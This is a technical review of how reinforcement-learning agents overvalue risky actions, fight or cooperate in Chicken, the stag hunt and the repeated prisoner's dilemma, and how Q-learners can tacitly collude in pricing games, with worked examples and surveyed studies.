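An action whose payoffs vary widely is easy to overvalue, but that action is not always the aggressive one. In Chicken the aggressive action has the more variable payoffs, in the stag hunt the cooperative action does, and in the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of the two actions vary equally. Learning agents become aggressive in some experiments, but the incentives in those experiments are enough to explain the aggression, and the experiments did not test whether the agents overvalued it.

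### Which action has the wider spread

An action's payoff in these games varies only with the other player's move. The table shows the gap between each action's two possible payoffs.

| Game | Cooperative action | Other action | Wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Dove: 3 or 1 (gap 2) | Hawk: 4 or 0 (gap 4) | Hawk |
| Stag hunt | Stag: 4 or 0 (gap 4) | Hare: always 2 (gap 0) | Stag |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate: 3 or 0 (gap 3) | Defect: 4 or 1 (gap 3) | Neither |

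The standard deviation of an action's payoff is this gap multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the other player does not cooperate. Since p is the same for both of an agent's actions, the standard deviation of Hawk's payoff is always twice that of Dove's.

Suppose an agent in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken tries each action 25 times. Hawk's average payoff is about 0.29 too high when Hawk looks better, while Dove's is only about 0.07 too high when Dove looks better. The agent therefore overestimates its currently preferred action more when that action is aggressive, so in this sense the second step of the argument from biased estimates to conflict holds in Chicken. In the long run, the hot stove effect works in the opposite direction, because an agent that starts badly with Hawk stops trying it.

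Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish two motives for not cooperating. *Greed* is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, and *fear* is what it gains by defecting against a defector. It follows that defecting has the wider spread of payoffs exactly when greed is larger than fear. In Chicken, where Hawk counts as defecting, greed is 4 − 3 = 1 and fear is 0 − 1 = −1. In the stag hunt, greed is −2 and fear is 2. In the prisoner's dilemma both are 1, but if the payoff for mutual defection were 0.5 instead of 1, fear would fall to 0.5 and defecting would have the wider spread. Noisy estimates are therefore more likely to inflate the value of attacking for gain than of attacking for protection.

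### If both players overvalue Hawk

If the other player plays Hawk with probability p, Hawk is worth 4 − 4p and Dove is worth 3 − 2p. These are equal at p = 0.5, which is the mixed equilibrium. Now suppose that both players overvalue Hawk by 0.4. The two actions then look equally good when

4 − 4p + 0.4 = 3 − 2p

which gives p = 0.7. The chance that both fight rises from 0.25 to 0.49. More generally, if both players overvalue Hawk by b, each plays it with probability (1 + b)/2.

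| Overvaluation of Hawk | Chance of Hawk | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This calculation assumes that both players share a fixed bias, but a learner's error changes as it plays. At p = 0.7, Hawk earns 1.2 on average, not the 1.6 that the biased players expect, and they play it often enough to discover the difference. In a plain average of Hawk's payoffs, the typical error from chance would be about 0.4 after 21 tries and 0.08 after 500.

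If only one player has the bias, the unbiased player fights more often in the mixed equilibrium, 70% of the time compared with 50% for the biased player, because each player's mixture has to make the other indifferent. Clashes rise only to 35%, and the biased player earns 1.4 while the unbiased one still earns 2. Two learners are unlikely to end up at this equilibrium, because each can easily leave it if it can settle into a role.

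The mixed equilibrium better describes a large population whose members meet at random. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a hawk-dove example in which the population settles at half hawks, because whichever type is rarer does better. Its payoffs differ from those used here, but a bias of 0.4 would again raise the share of hawks to 70%.

How people are matched also affects how they play. In the laboratory games in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, play came close to the mixed equilibrium when all the players belonged to one population. When the same people played in two separate populations, they moved towards one population being more hawkish than the other. If a pair has fully settled into such roles, a bias of 0.4 changes nothing, because the player who yields gets 1 and would get 0 by fighting back. Only an error larger than 1 would make fighting look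 better. The same bias can therefore nearly double the number of clashes or leave it at zero, depending on how the players are matched.

*Learned Collusion* (2023) tested how a fixed bias affects Q-learners, but the bias favored cooperation rather than aggression. A player in its repeated game cooperates if its estimated value for cooperating, plus a constant, exceeds its estimated value for defecting. In one example, giving one player a bias of 2 raised the frequency of joint cooperation from 16% to 50%. With a bias of 4, the frequency was only 19%, because the other player learned to exploit the biased one. A lasting bias can therefore change how learners treat each other, but the size of the effect depends on how the opponent adapts.

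### The same error in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, an agent that overvalues stag by 0.4 hunts stag whenever its partner does so more than 40% of the time, while an agent with accurate values would need its partner to do so more than half the time. Such overestimation can cause fights in Chicken, but here it makes cooperation easier.

This could matter because learners often fail to cooperate in this game. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) explain why in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. Each player starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, and hunts only if that probability is above some threshold. Two players who start above the threshold both hunt and become more confident in each other, while two who start below it settle on the safe action. If the penalty for hunting alone is large enough, even slight doubt about its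 partner leads a player to choose the safe action.

Suppose each player's starting belief is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the threshold drops from 50% to 40%, the chance that both players start above it rises from 25% to 36%, and the chance that both start below it falls from 25% to 16%. Peysakhovich and Lerer did not study overestimation. Their remedy was to count the partner's reward as part of each agent's own, which also makes hunting more attractive.

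### Apples and wolves

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-networks on two games that became standard tests of conflict between learning agents. In Gathering, two agents collect apples in a small grid world and receive a reward of 1 for each. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits temporarily remove the other agent. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to attack is to collect apples without competition.

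After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed a rival for a long time. Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful and aggressive agents against each other and recorded their scores. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which attacking earns a higher score whatever the other agent does, so an agent with perfectly accurate values would also have had reason to attack.

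Some of their other results could fit either explanation. Agents with a higher discount factor attacked more, and a higher discount factor also lets maximization bias build up further. But the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, from apples collected while it is gone, so patient agents have a better reason to attack. When apples were extremely plentiful, even the patient agents left each other alone, which is consistent with a response to incentives. Agents with a larger store of past experience attacked less. More data can make value estimates less noisy, but Leibo and colleagues think the extra experience mainly helped agents learn to dodge.

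In Wolfpack, two agents chase a prey. When one touches it, each agent within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The uncooperative choice is to hunt alone, which is not really an attack on the partner. The agents hunted together more when the group reward or the capture distance was larger, so incentives again account for the main result.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger network helps agents learn the harder behavior, which is aiming the beam in Gathering and coordinating the hunt in Wolfpack. So an agent may be peaceful only because it has not learned how to fight.

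Depending on the settings, Wolfpack's payoffs resembled Chicken, the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma, so overestimation of the riskier choice should favour hunting alone in some versions and hunting together in others. Leibo and colleagues could not have seen this, because they did not compare the networks' values with the true returns in either Wolfpack or Gathering. The agents in both games used Q-learning's ordinary maximum, so overestimation was likely, but its size and which actions it favoured are unknown. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses Gathering, with policies written by language models.

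### Pecking orders and collisions

Aggression also appears in agents that never take a maximum over action values. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train groups of six agents to play Chicken in random pairs. Each agent could see which opponent it faced. Within each pair, one agent came to play Hawk and the other Dove, and these relationships formed a pecking order.

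The payoffs explain why the arrangement lasts. A lone Hawk got 5 and its opponent lost 2, two Doves got 0 each, and two Hawks lost 10 each. An agent facing an opponent that always fights therefore loses 2 if it yields and 10 if it fights back. If the agents had played the mixed equilibrium, each would have chosen Hawk about 38% of the time, and 15% of their meetings would have ended in a fight. The average payoff would have been about −0.8, compared with 1.5 when one agent reliably yields. The hierarchy avoids fights, even though it requires some agents to be very aggressive towards others.

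Which agent ends up on top seems to be a matter of chance. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, and drawing 300 times at random from the 720 possible strict rankings would give about 245 different ones. When Rachum and colleagues made it harder for agents to recognize their opponents, the dominance relationships weakened. Aggression emerged even though maximization bias from a Q-learning target could not have been present. Some other kind of overestimation could still have been present, because the researchers did not compare the agents' value estimates with their returns.

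In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) found similar roles in agents that did use deep Q-networks. Two agents had to cross a grid without colliding. They received a reward for reaching the far side, a small penalty for each step, and a large penalty for a collision, which ended the episode. Although their starting positions were symmetric, one agent learned to go straight ahead while the other learned to step aside or wait.

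Each agent does best by going straight if the other gives way and by giving way if the other goes straight. Reddi and Vinnicombe attribute the agents' roles to these payoffs, and report that the agent that finds the reward first becomes the hawk. Early luck might have this effect partly through inflated values, since the first agent to succeed may assign a high value to the straight path before its rival does. But the researchers did not compare the agents' estimated values with actual returns, and accurate values would support the same final roles.

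Learners have also clashed in Chicken because of a different kind of error. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) first trained simple gradient learners, and one of each pair ended up always going straight while the other always swerved. He then trained learners that predict how their opponent will change in response to them. In some versions, each learner predicted that going straight would make the other swerve. When this expectation was strong enough in both, they could both end up going straight, the worst outcome for each. This result supports the last step of the argument, that a lasting error in favour of aggression can cause conflict, but the error came from a wrong prediction about the opponent, so correcting maximization bias would not have removed it.

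### The missing experiment

The obvious test is to replace Q-learning with double Q-learning, leave everything else the same, and count attacks. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

The closest study is Xie and Szolnoki's *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (2025). They simulated 40,000 players on a grid, each of whom could choose whether to contribute to shared funds. The simulation multiplied the contributions by a factor r and divided them equally among the members of each group. A player's reputation rose when they contributed, fell when they did not, and could count towards their rewards.

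When reputations could change, double Q-learning led to more cooperation than Q-learning if r was below 3, and about as much if r was high. When reputations were fixed, Q-learning sometimes led to slightly more cooperation. Xie and Szolnoki dismiss those runs as unrealistic, but the runs still show that the correction does not always help.

The difference is also hard to attribute to overestimation. The learning rate was 0.8, so the estimates depended heavily on the latest payoff and were extremely noisy. The double learners also acted on whichever of their two tables contained the higher value, which itself favours lucky estimates. Xie and Szolnoki did not measure how far either method's values were from the true ones. Contributing nothing is also free-riding rather than an attack on another player.

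A direct test could use Gathering, where attacks are easy to count. *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020) trained agents with Double DQN on a version of the game, against opponents that did not learn. The test would train some pairs of agents with DQN and others with Double DQN, keeping the networks, data and exploration the same. It would then compare how often the two groups fire.

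The experiment would also have to measure the agents' action values, because Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN leaves much of the bias in place in Atari games. At intervals, the researchers could freeze both agents and pick a sample of situations. They would record the estimated value of firing and of each alternative, then play out every choice many times to find its true average return. The main result would be how much more the agents overvalue firing than its alternatives. Freezing the opponent keeps the estimates from becoming more outdated during the measurement, and training against fixed opponents first would help to separate that error from maximization bias.

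Testing a second game would help rule out other explanations. Double Q-learning might reduce attacks only because it learns more slowly and so never learns to use the beam well. If the cause is overestimation of risky actions, switching to Double Q-learning should reduce fighting in a game like Chicken and cooperation in a game like the stag hunt. Versions of Wolfpack could provide both kinds of game. If agents became more cooperative in every version, that would suggest another cause.

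### When overvaluing a fight pays

Overvaluing Hawk can also be an advantage, because opponents may learn to yield. Suppose again that a rival fights in 60% of rounds, so that yielding is slightly better than fighting, and that this rival is unbiased. An agent that overvalues Hawk by 0.4 keeps fighting anyway. The rival now does worse by fighting back than by yielding, so it may learn to yield. The biased agent then gets 4 per round instead of the 1 it would have got by yielding itself.

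Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, worked out when such a bias would spread through a population. In their model, two individuals can each claim the same prize, worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. Individuals misjudge their rival's strength by a random amount, and overconfident ones also overrate their own. Overconfident individuals lose some fights, but they also win prizes that stronger, more cautious rivals leave unclaimed.

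In the simplest version, where misjudgments have a fixed size and are equally likely to be up or down, everyone becomes overconfident if the prize exceeds 1.5 times the cost of a fight. Between one third and 1.5 times the cost, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, or everyone can be unbiased if misjudgments are small. Below one third, the population can settle on underconfidence. If misjudgments follow a normal distribution, the dividing line is at a prize of about 0.7 times the cost. Larger misjudgments favour a larger bias in the direction set by the prize and cost.

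The model includes the standard hawk-dove game as a special case. A Hawk has unlimited confidence and always claims the prize, while a Dove has no confidence and never claims it. Johnson and Fowler found that moderately overconfident individuals do better than either, because they still back down from rivals who seem much stronger.

One objection to their model is that two individuals who both hold back get nothing, while two Doves in Chicken get 3 each. This makes holding back less attractive than it is in many real conflicts. But in a simulation in *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions*, both animals could get food when neither fought, and selection still favoured those that overestimated the food's value. It never favoured underestimation, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a simulation of war, overconfident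 states also came to outnumber unbiased ones.

These models concern inherited biases, which losing a fight does not correct. A Q-learner's overestimate comes from noise, whether or not it helps the learner, and each lost fight tends to reduce it. The learner benefits only if the overestimate lasts until its rival backs down, and if both have the same bias, they may fight for a long time before that happens. Johnson and Fowler's model also predicts more conflict as the prize grows, so a bias that benefits individuals can still make fights more common.

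The biologists McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, studied groups of reinforcement learners in a competitive game where one of two actions ends up more rewarding than the other. Because the others are also learning, an individual can exploit them by steering them towards the less rewarding action. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* modelled the evolution of a tendency to inflate learned values. In a symmetric game, selection pushed the population towards having no bias. Once the population was unbiased, however, an individual with a small bias in either direction did better than its unbiased neighbours.

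## Starting values, exploration and learning rates in repeated games

Inflated values can also make learners cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Q-learners that start with high values for every action may stop defecting because it earns less than they estimated. The designer chooses these high values, unlike those caused by maximization bias. Whether the cooperation lasts depends on the payoffs, the exploration rate and the learning rate.

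### From defection to cooperation in three phases

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) studies a Q-learner that plays against a copy of itself. Both players use the same Q-table, and the state is the pair of moves from the last round.

| Last round | Always defect | Lose-shift | Grim trigger | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
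| Both defected | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Both cooperated | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only one defected | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Two Pavlov (win-stay lose-shift) players can recover from mistakes. If one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Two grim trigger players would defect from then on.

With the payoffs used in this report, a player who defects against Pavlov gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in the next round (1 instead of 3), so Pavlov is an equilibrium if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, and the starting values can determine which one the players reach.

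With γ = 0.6, mutual defection forever is worth 2.5 and mutual cooperation forever is worth 7.5. Bertrand and colleagues first considered players that never explore and that begin by defecting in every state. They proved that these players learn Pavlov if the starting value of cooperating is

- between 2.5 and 4.375 after mutual defection, and
- between 4.375 and 7.5 after mutual cooperation.

The starting value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must also be higher than that of defecting after mutual defection.

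These values are far too high for how the players behave at first. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating once is worth only 0 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5. But these values are still below 7.5, the value of cooperating in either state once both players follow Pavlov.

For example, suppose the table's values in the state after mutual defection are 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating, and in the state after mutual cooperation they are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating. The learning rate α is 0.1, and both players defected in the last round.

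In the first phase, both players keep defecting and receive 1 each. The first target is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4, so the entry for defecting falls from 5 to 4.9. It continues to fall toward 2.5 and is just below 4 after 13 rounds. The entry for cooperating is still 4 because the players have not used it, so they now cooperate after mutual defection, which is the lose-shift strategy.

In the second phase, the players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because after mutual cooperation the estimated value of defecting is still higher than that of cooperating (7 against 6). But each time they defect there, they receive only 1 and return to a state with lower values. After eight rounds of alternation, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation has fallen from 7 to 5.91, below the 6 for cooperating, so the players now follow the Pavlov strategy.

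In the third phase, they cooperate in every round, and the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 6 toward 7.5. Nothing lowers it again, so the players keep playing Pavlov.

Nearly all the limits on the starting values have a clear role in this process. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection started below 2.5, defecting would always look better and the players would never leave the first phase. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation started below 4.375, the players would alternate forever, because the value of defecting there never falls below 4.375. If the value of cooperating there started above 7.5, it would fall once the players began to cooperate, and defecting could look better again.

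### Exploration, neural networks and separate players

Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to players that explore. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, the players reach Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α.

They then ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many pairs of learning and exploration rates, always with optimistic starting values. The payoffs favoured cooperation more than those above. Defecting against a cooperator gained only 0.2, while mutual cooperation yielded 1.6 more than mutual defection. Lower learning and exploration rates made cooperation more likely. When the players took the lower-valued action in a fifth of rounds, they never learned to cooperate.

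A deep Q-network also learned Pavlov. Its starting values are hard to set directly, so Bertrand and colleagues first trained it for 500 iterations against an opponent that moved at random. The network then played against itself while its exploration gradually decreased, and it reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

Training against a random opponent also inflates the values, because such an opponent cooperates half the time. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.6, defecting is then worth 6.25 and cooperating 5.25 in every state. Starting from these values, with α = 0.1 and no exploration, also leads to Pavlov. The theorem allows a value of at most 4.375 for cooperating after mutual defection, and 5.25 exceeds that, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not all necessary.

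The proof's main limitation is that it depends on both players sharing one table. Their estimated value of defecting falls at the same time, so they switch to cooperation together. If one of two separate learners switched alone, it would receive 0 instead of 3. However, Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners moved between several strategies but still played Pavlov most of the time.

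Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested starting values with separate tables. The simulations covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs and settings, with 100 games of a million rounds for each combination. Every table entry started at the value of permanent mutual cooperation in the optimistic version (7.5 in the example above) and at the value of permanent mutual defection in the pessimistic version (2.5).

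Cooperation was lower with pessimistic starting values across the range of payoffs and settings. The three phases would suggest this, because mutual defection does not lower the value a player puts on defecting if that value is already 2.5. But the payoffs at which cooperation began to appear were about the same in both versions. Schaefer also compared the learners with people who had played the game in laboratory experiments, and the optimistic learners predicted people's cooperation rates better.

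### Cycles of cooperation without memory

The Pavlov strategy requires players to remember the last round. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found that Q-learners without memory can also cooperate much of the time, although they cannot reward or punish each other's moves.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player has $2 and can keep it or put it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, each player gets $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money pays $0.20 more whatever the other player does.

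The players started with optimistic values and explored in 10% of rounds throughout. When g was low, they learned to defect. When g was high, they mostly cooperated, with occasional spells of defection.

The cycles arise because a player updates an action's estimate only when it takes that action. Suppose γ = 0.9 and both of a player's estimates are close to 34.

| Moves | Target for the player's action | Effect on its estimate |
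|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3.6 + 0.9 × 34 = 34.2 | Rises slightly |
| Player defects alone | 3.8 + 0.9 × 34 = 34.4 | Rises |
| Player cooperates alone | 1.8 + 0.9 × 34 = 32.4 | Falls |
| Both defect | 2 + 0.9 × 34 = 32.6 | Falls |

While both players cooperate, their occasional random defections earn high rewards. Eventually one player's estimate for defecting overtakes its estimate for cooperating, and it switches to defecting. The other player now gets low rewards from cooperating and soon switches too. Both then defect in most rounds, so their estimates for defecting fall quickly. Their estimates for cooperating barely change because they rarely cooperate, and soon these estimates are the higher ones again.

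Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the players' estimates *spontaneous coupling*. They analysed it in a simplified version of the game, in which time is continuous and both players start with the same values. If the exploration rate ε is above

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

the players always end up defecting. This threshold is 0.67 for g = 1.8 and 0.18 for g = 1.2. Below it, the starting values decide whether the players end up defecting or cooperate at least half the time. For g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the formula for the cooperative outcome gives a share of about 99%.

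This cooperation depends on inaccurate estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that if a learner updates the estimates for all its actions equally fast, the cycles disappear and the players learn to defect. A player could update them equally fast if it also saw what the other action would have earned.

### Whether cooperation survives constant exploration

Many simulations of cooperating Q-learners reduce exploration to zero over time. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that this causes much of the apparent cooperation, and that what look like rewards and punishments may be artefacts of the learning process. Two players who have stopped exploring can keep cooperating because neither tests whether defecting would give a higher payoff.

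The objection is weaker against Pavlov, since defecting against a Pavlov player really does not increase a player's long-run reward if γ is high enough. But Bertrand and colleagues' players also need low exploration to learn Pavlov. Real pricing programs would probably have to keep exploring, because demand and competitors change.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, answered the objection by keeping both the exploration rate and the learning rate constant. Their players had separate tables and remembered one round. Such players never settle permanently on one strategy, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time they spent on cooperative strategies.

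They argued that this share depends on how easily noise can push the players out of each equilibrium. The players leave an equilibrium when the estimated values of cooperating and defecting switch order in some state. This is most likely in the state where the two estimates are closest, so a larger gap there indicates a more stable equilibrium.

With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, γ = 0.6 and almost no exploration, the gaps are as follows.

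| Last round | Gap if both always defect | Gap if both play Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 1 | 0.2 |
| Both cooperated | 1 | 0.2 |
| Only one defected | 1 | 2.2 |

The smallest gap is 1 for always defecting and 0.2 for Pavlov, so noise should end cooperation much more easily than it ends defection. A higher discount factor γ widens Pavlov's smallest gap, which is 2γ − 1, but the gap stays below 1 for any γ below 1. With these payoffs, high starting values can lead the players to Pavlov, but under constant exploration the players should spend most of their time defecting.

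More generally, Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperation dominates when γ exceeds

2(T + P − R − S) / { (1 − ε) · [2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)] }

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. If mutual cooperation paid 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold would be 0.6 without exploration and about 0.77 with ε = 0.1.

The formula also fits Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, which used γ = 0.6. With their payoffs, the threshold is 0.25 without exploration and rises to about 0.76 when the players take the lower-valued action in a fifth of rounds. No cooperation appeared in the simulations with that much exploration.

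Meylahn and Schäfer tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. They evaluated it with the macro F1 score, which combines how often a prediction is right with how many of the actual cases it finds, averaged over both outcomes. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95.

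The score depended on what counted as cooperation. It was about 0.95 for predicting whether both players defected in more than half of rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for predicting whether both cooperated in more than half. Near and above the threshold, one player often cooperated while the other defected, and they took turns in the two roles. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the formula shows where mutual defection stops dominating, which is a weaker result than showing where the players fully cooperate.

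The ten runs also varied the starting values from the lowest possible payoff to the highest. When the learning and exploration rates were high enough, the players ended up with nearly the same shares of time whatever values they started with. When the rates were low, the starting values still mattered after 200 million rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the effect of the starting values always disappears eventually if the learning rate is small enough, but have not proved it.

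Constant exploration does not fully answer the objection, because Banchio and Mantegazza's players also explored throughout and their cooperation still came from errors in their estimates. Meylahn and Schäfer's result is stronger because it depends on a strategy that does not reward defection.

### When a tilt toward cooperation pays

A player might still do better with a different algorithm. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, also circulated as *Learned Collusion*, asked whether players who each cared only about their own payoff would choose the fixed bias toward cooperating described earlier. This bias does not change the Q-table and, unlike a high starting value, never fades.

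Compte's players had no memory. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2.5 and a lone cooperator lost 0.5. The players explored in 10% of rounds, used a high learning rate of 0.5, and started with a slightly higher estimate for defecting than for cooperating. Compte averaged 90 runs of 10,000 rounds for each pair of tilts. The estimates were on the same scale as single-round payoffs, so a tilt of 0.04 is small.

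| Tilt of player 1 | Tilt of player 2 | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 74% |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 19% |

When neither player has a tilt, a player that adopts a tilt of 0.04 raises its own payoff from 1.16 to 1.45, and its partner gains even more. If both have a tilt of 0.04, neither gains by changing it, and dropping it would reduce a player's payoff from 1.74 to 1.56. The same is true if both have a tilt of 0.06, so the game has two equilibria with a tilt. An untilted partner learns to exploit a tilt of 0.08, which is the bias of 4 mentioned earlier.

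The tilt benefits the players by helping them avoid long spells of mutual defection. Without it, both players usually have to happen to try cooperating at about the same time to end such a spell, and with 10% exploration that occurs in only 0.25% of rounds. A player that tries cooperating alone loses 0.5, which reinforces its estimate that defecting is better. With the tilt, the players return to cooperation before their estimates fall low enough to keep them defecting.

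This benefit depends on the settings. With a learning rate of 0.1, players without a tilt both defected so persistently that neither could gain by being the only one to adopt a tilt, although a tilt of 0.06 for both players was also an equilibrium. When a lone cooperator received 0.5 instead of losing 0.5, players without a tilt already cooperated most of the time in runs of 100,000 rounds, and having no tilt was the only equilibrium.

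Random payoffs made the tilt more useful. When each player's payoffs varied independently, two players without a tilt both cooperated in only 8% of rounds and earned 1.12 on average. In the equilibria with a tilt, players earned between 1.56 and 1.88. Independent variation makes it hard for two untilted players to switch to cooperation together, because one player's estimates may favour cooperating while the other's favour defecting.

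### Sellers that learn to cooperate

Cooperation counts as collusion when the players are competing sellers. Cooperating then means charging a high price, and defecting means undercutting the other seller. If both keep prices high, they earn more at their customers' expense. Bertrand and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers usually regard cooperation between agents as desirable, while economists studying markets regard it as harmful.

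Compte also tested the tilt in a pricing game between two sellers, where each would earn 1.97 per round under competition and 3.53 if they maximized their joint profit. Without the tilt, both sellers charged the competitive price of 1.4 about 60% of the time and earned about 2.25 per round. With an equilibrium tilt toward prices that would be profitable if the rival matched them, they earned about 3.0, and the most common price was 1.8.

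Some evidence of the effect comes from outside simulations. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools raised profit margins only when several competitors used them. Meylahn and Schäfer think such collusion is most likely legal under current antitrust law. They do not yet call their own result collusion, because they would first have to show that firms have reason to choose these algorithms. Compte's equilibria provide part of that argument, but his sellers could choose only the size of the tilt, not a different kind of algorithm.

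Banchio and Mantegazza suggest that a market's operator could prevent the cycles they found by giving sellers' algorithms enough information to learn, after each sale, what their other prices would have earned. The algorithms could then update all their estimates at the same speed and would no longer undervalue undercutting.

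## Exploring optimistically against an opponent

An agent that explores optimistically acts as if each action had the highest value consistent with its data. This works well in a fixed environment because the agent keeps trying the actions it overrates and corrects its estimates. An opponent that chooses the outcomes can prevent that correction. If fighting is the only way to learn about an action, both sides also suffer losses whenever either one learns.

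### Upper confidence bounds

Optimistic starting values fade as the agent learns. An *upper confidence bound* instead adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's average payoff. Martin and Sandholm (2020), in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games*, give the formula for UCB1, a standard version for payoffs between 0 and 1. The agent takes the action a with the highest value of

(average payoff of a) + √(2 ln n / n(a))

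where n is the total number of tries so far and n(a) is the number of times the agent has tried a. The bonus has the same form as the one that can remove an epsilon-greedy agent's preference for safe actions.

Suppose that after 100 rounds the agent has tried one action 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.4. Their upper bounds are 0.92 and 1.36, so the agent takes the second action, although its average is lower.

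If the bounds are valid, this rule picks an action whose bound is at least as high as the best action's true value. The agent therefore loses little if the picked action's value is close to its bound, and if the value is much lower, trying the action brings the bound down. The agent can keep picking an action that is worse than the best by Δ only while twice that action's bonus is at least Δ, which limits it to about 8 ln n / Δ² tries in n rounds. With Δ = 0.2, that is about 1,840 tries in the first 10,000 rounds and 2,760 in the first million.

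### When the opponent chooses the outcomes

Both cases assume that an action's past payoffs indicate its future ones. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails, and here the agent gets 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. If the agent uses UCB1 and breaks ties by a fixed rule, an opponent who knows this can predict each move and show the other side, so the agent gets 0 in every round. The average payoffs of heads and tails both stay at 0, so the agent keeps switching between them, and more data do not improve its results. Over T rounds, always showing the better of the two sides would have earned at least T/2, and tossing a coin would have earned T/2 on average.

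The argument can also fail when the opponent is not hostile. Suppose two identical UCB1 agents play Chicken, with all payoffs divided by 4 to fit the formula. If they break ties in the same way, they make the same move in every round, so each finds that Dove earns 0.75 and Hawk earns 0. Whenever Hawk's bonus becomes large enough, both try Hawk at once. This happens about 30 times in 10,000 rounds, and neither agent ever learns that Hawk earns 1 against Dove.

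### Randomized rules

A learner that chooses at random is harder to exploit. *Exp3*, a standard method for payoffs that an opponent may control, assigns each action a probability and picks its move accordingly. It then estimates the chosen action's payoff as the observed payoff divided by the action's probability, and every other action's payoff as 0. If an action has a payoff of 0.5 and a probability of 0.2, its estimate is 2.5 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. Exp3 adds up each action's estimates over the rounds and makes actions with higher totals exponentially more likely.

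*Regret* is how far a learner falls short of a standard, which for Exp3 is the best single action in hindsight. *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) lists Exp3's regret as at most on the order of √(TK ln K) after T rounds with K actions. Its average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, even against an opponent who knows Exp3's action probabilities but not which actions it will draw. UCB1 does better in a fixed environment because its regret grows only logarithmically with T.

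Players with low regret can still keep changing their strategies. When two Exp3 learners play a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, but their current strategies do not converge, as Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. Their method adds a term that discourages extreme probabilities, which makes the current strategies converge. The guarantee is weak because the bound on the distance from equilibrium shrinks roughly as t^(−1/8), so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds.

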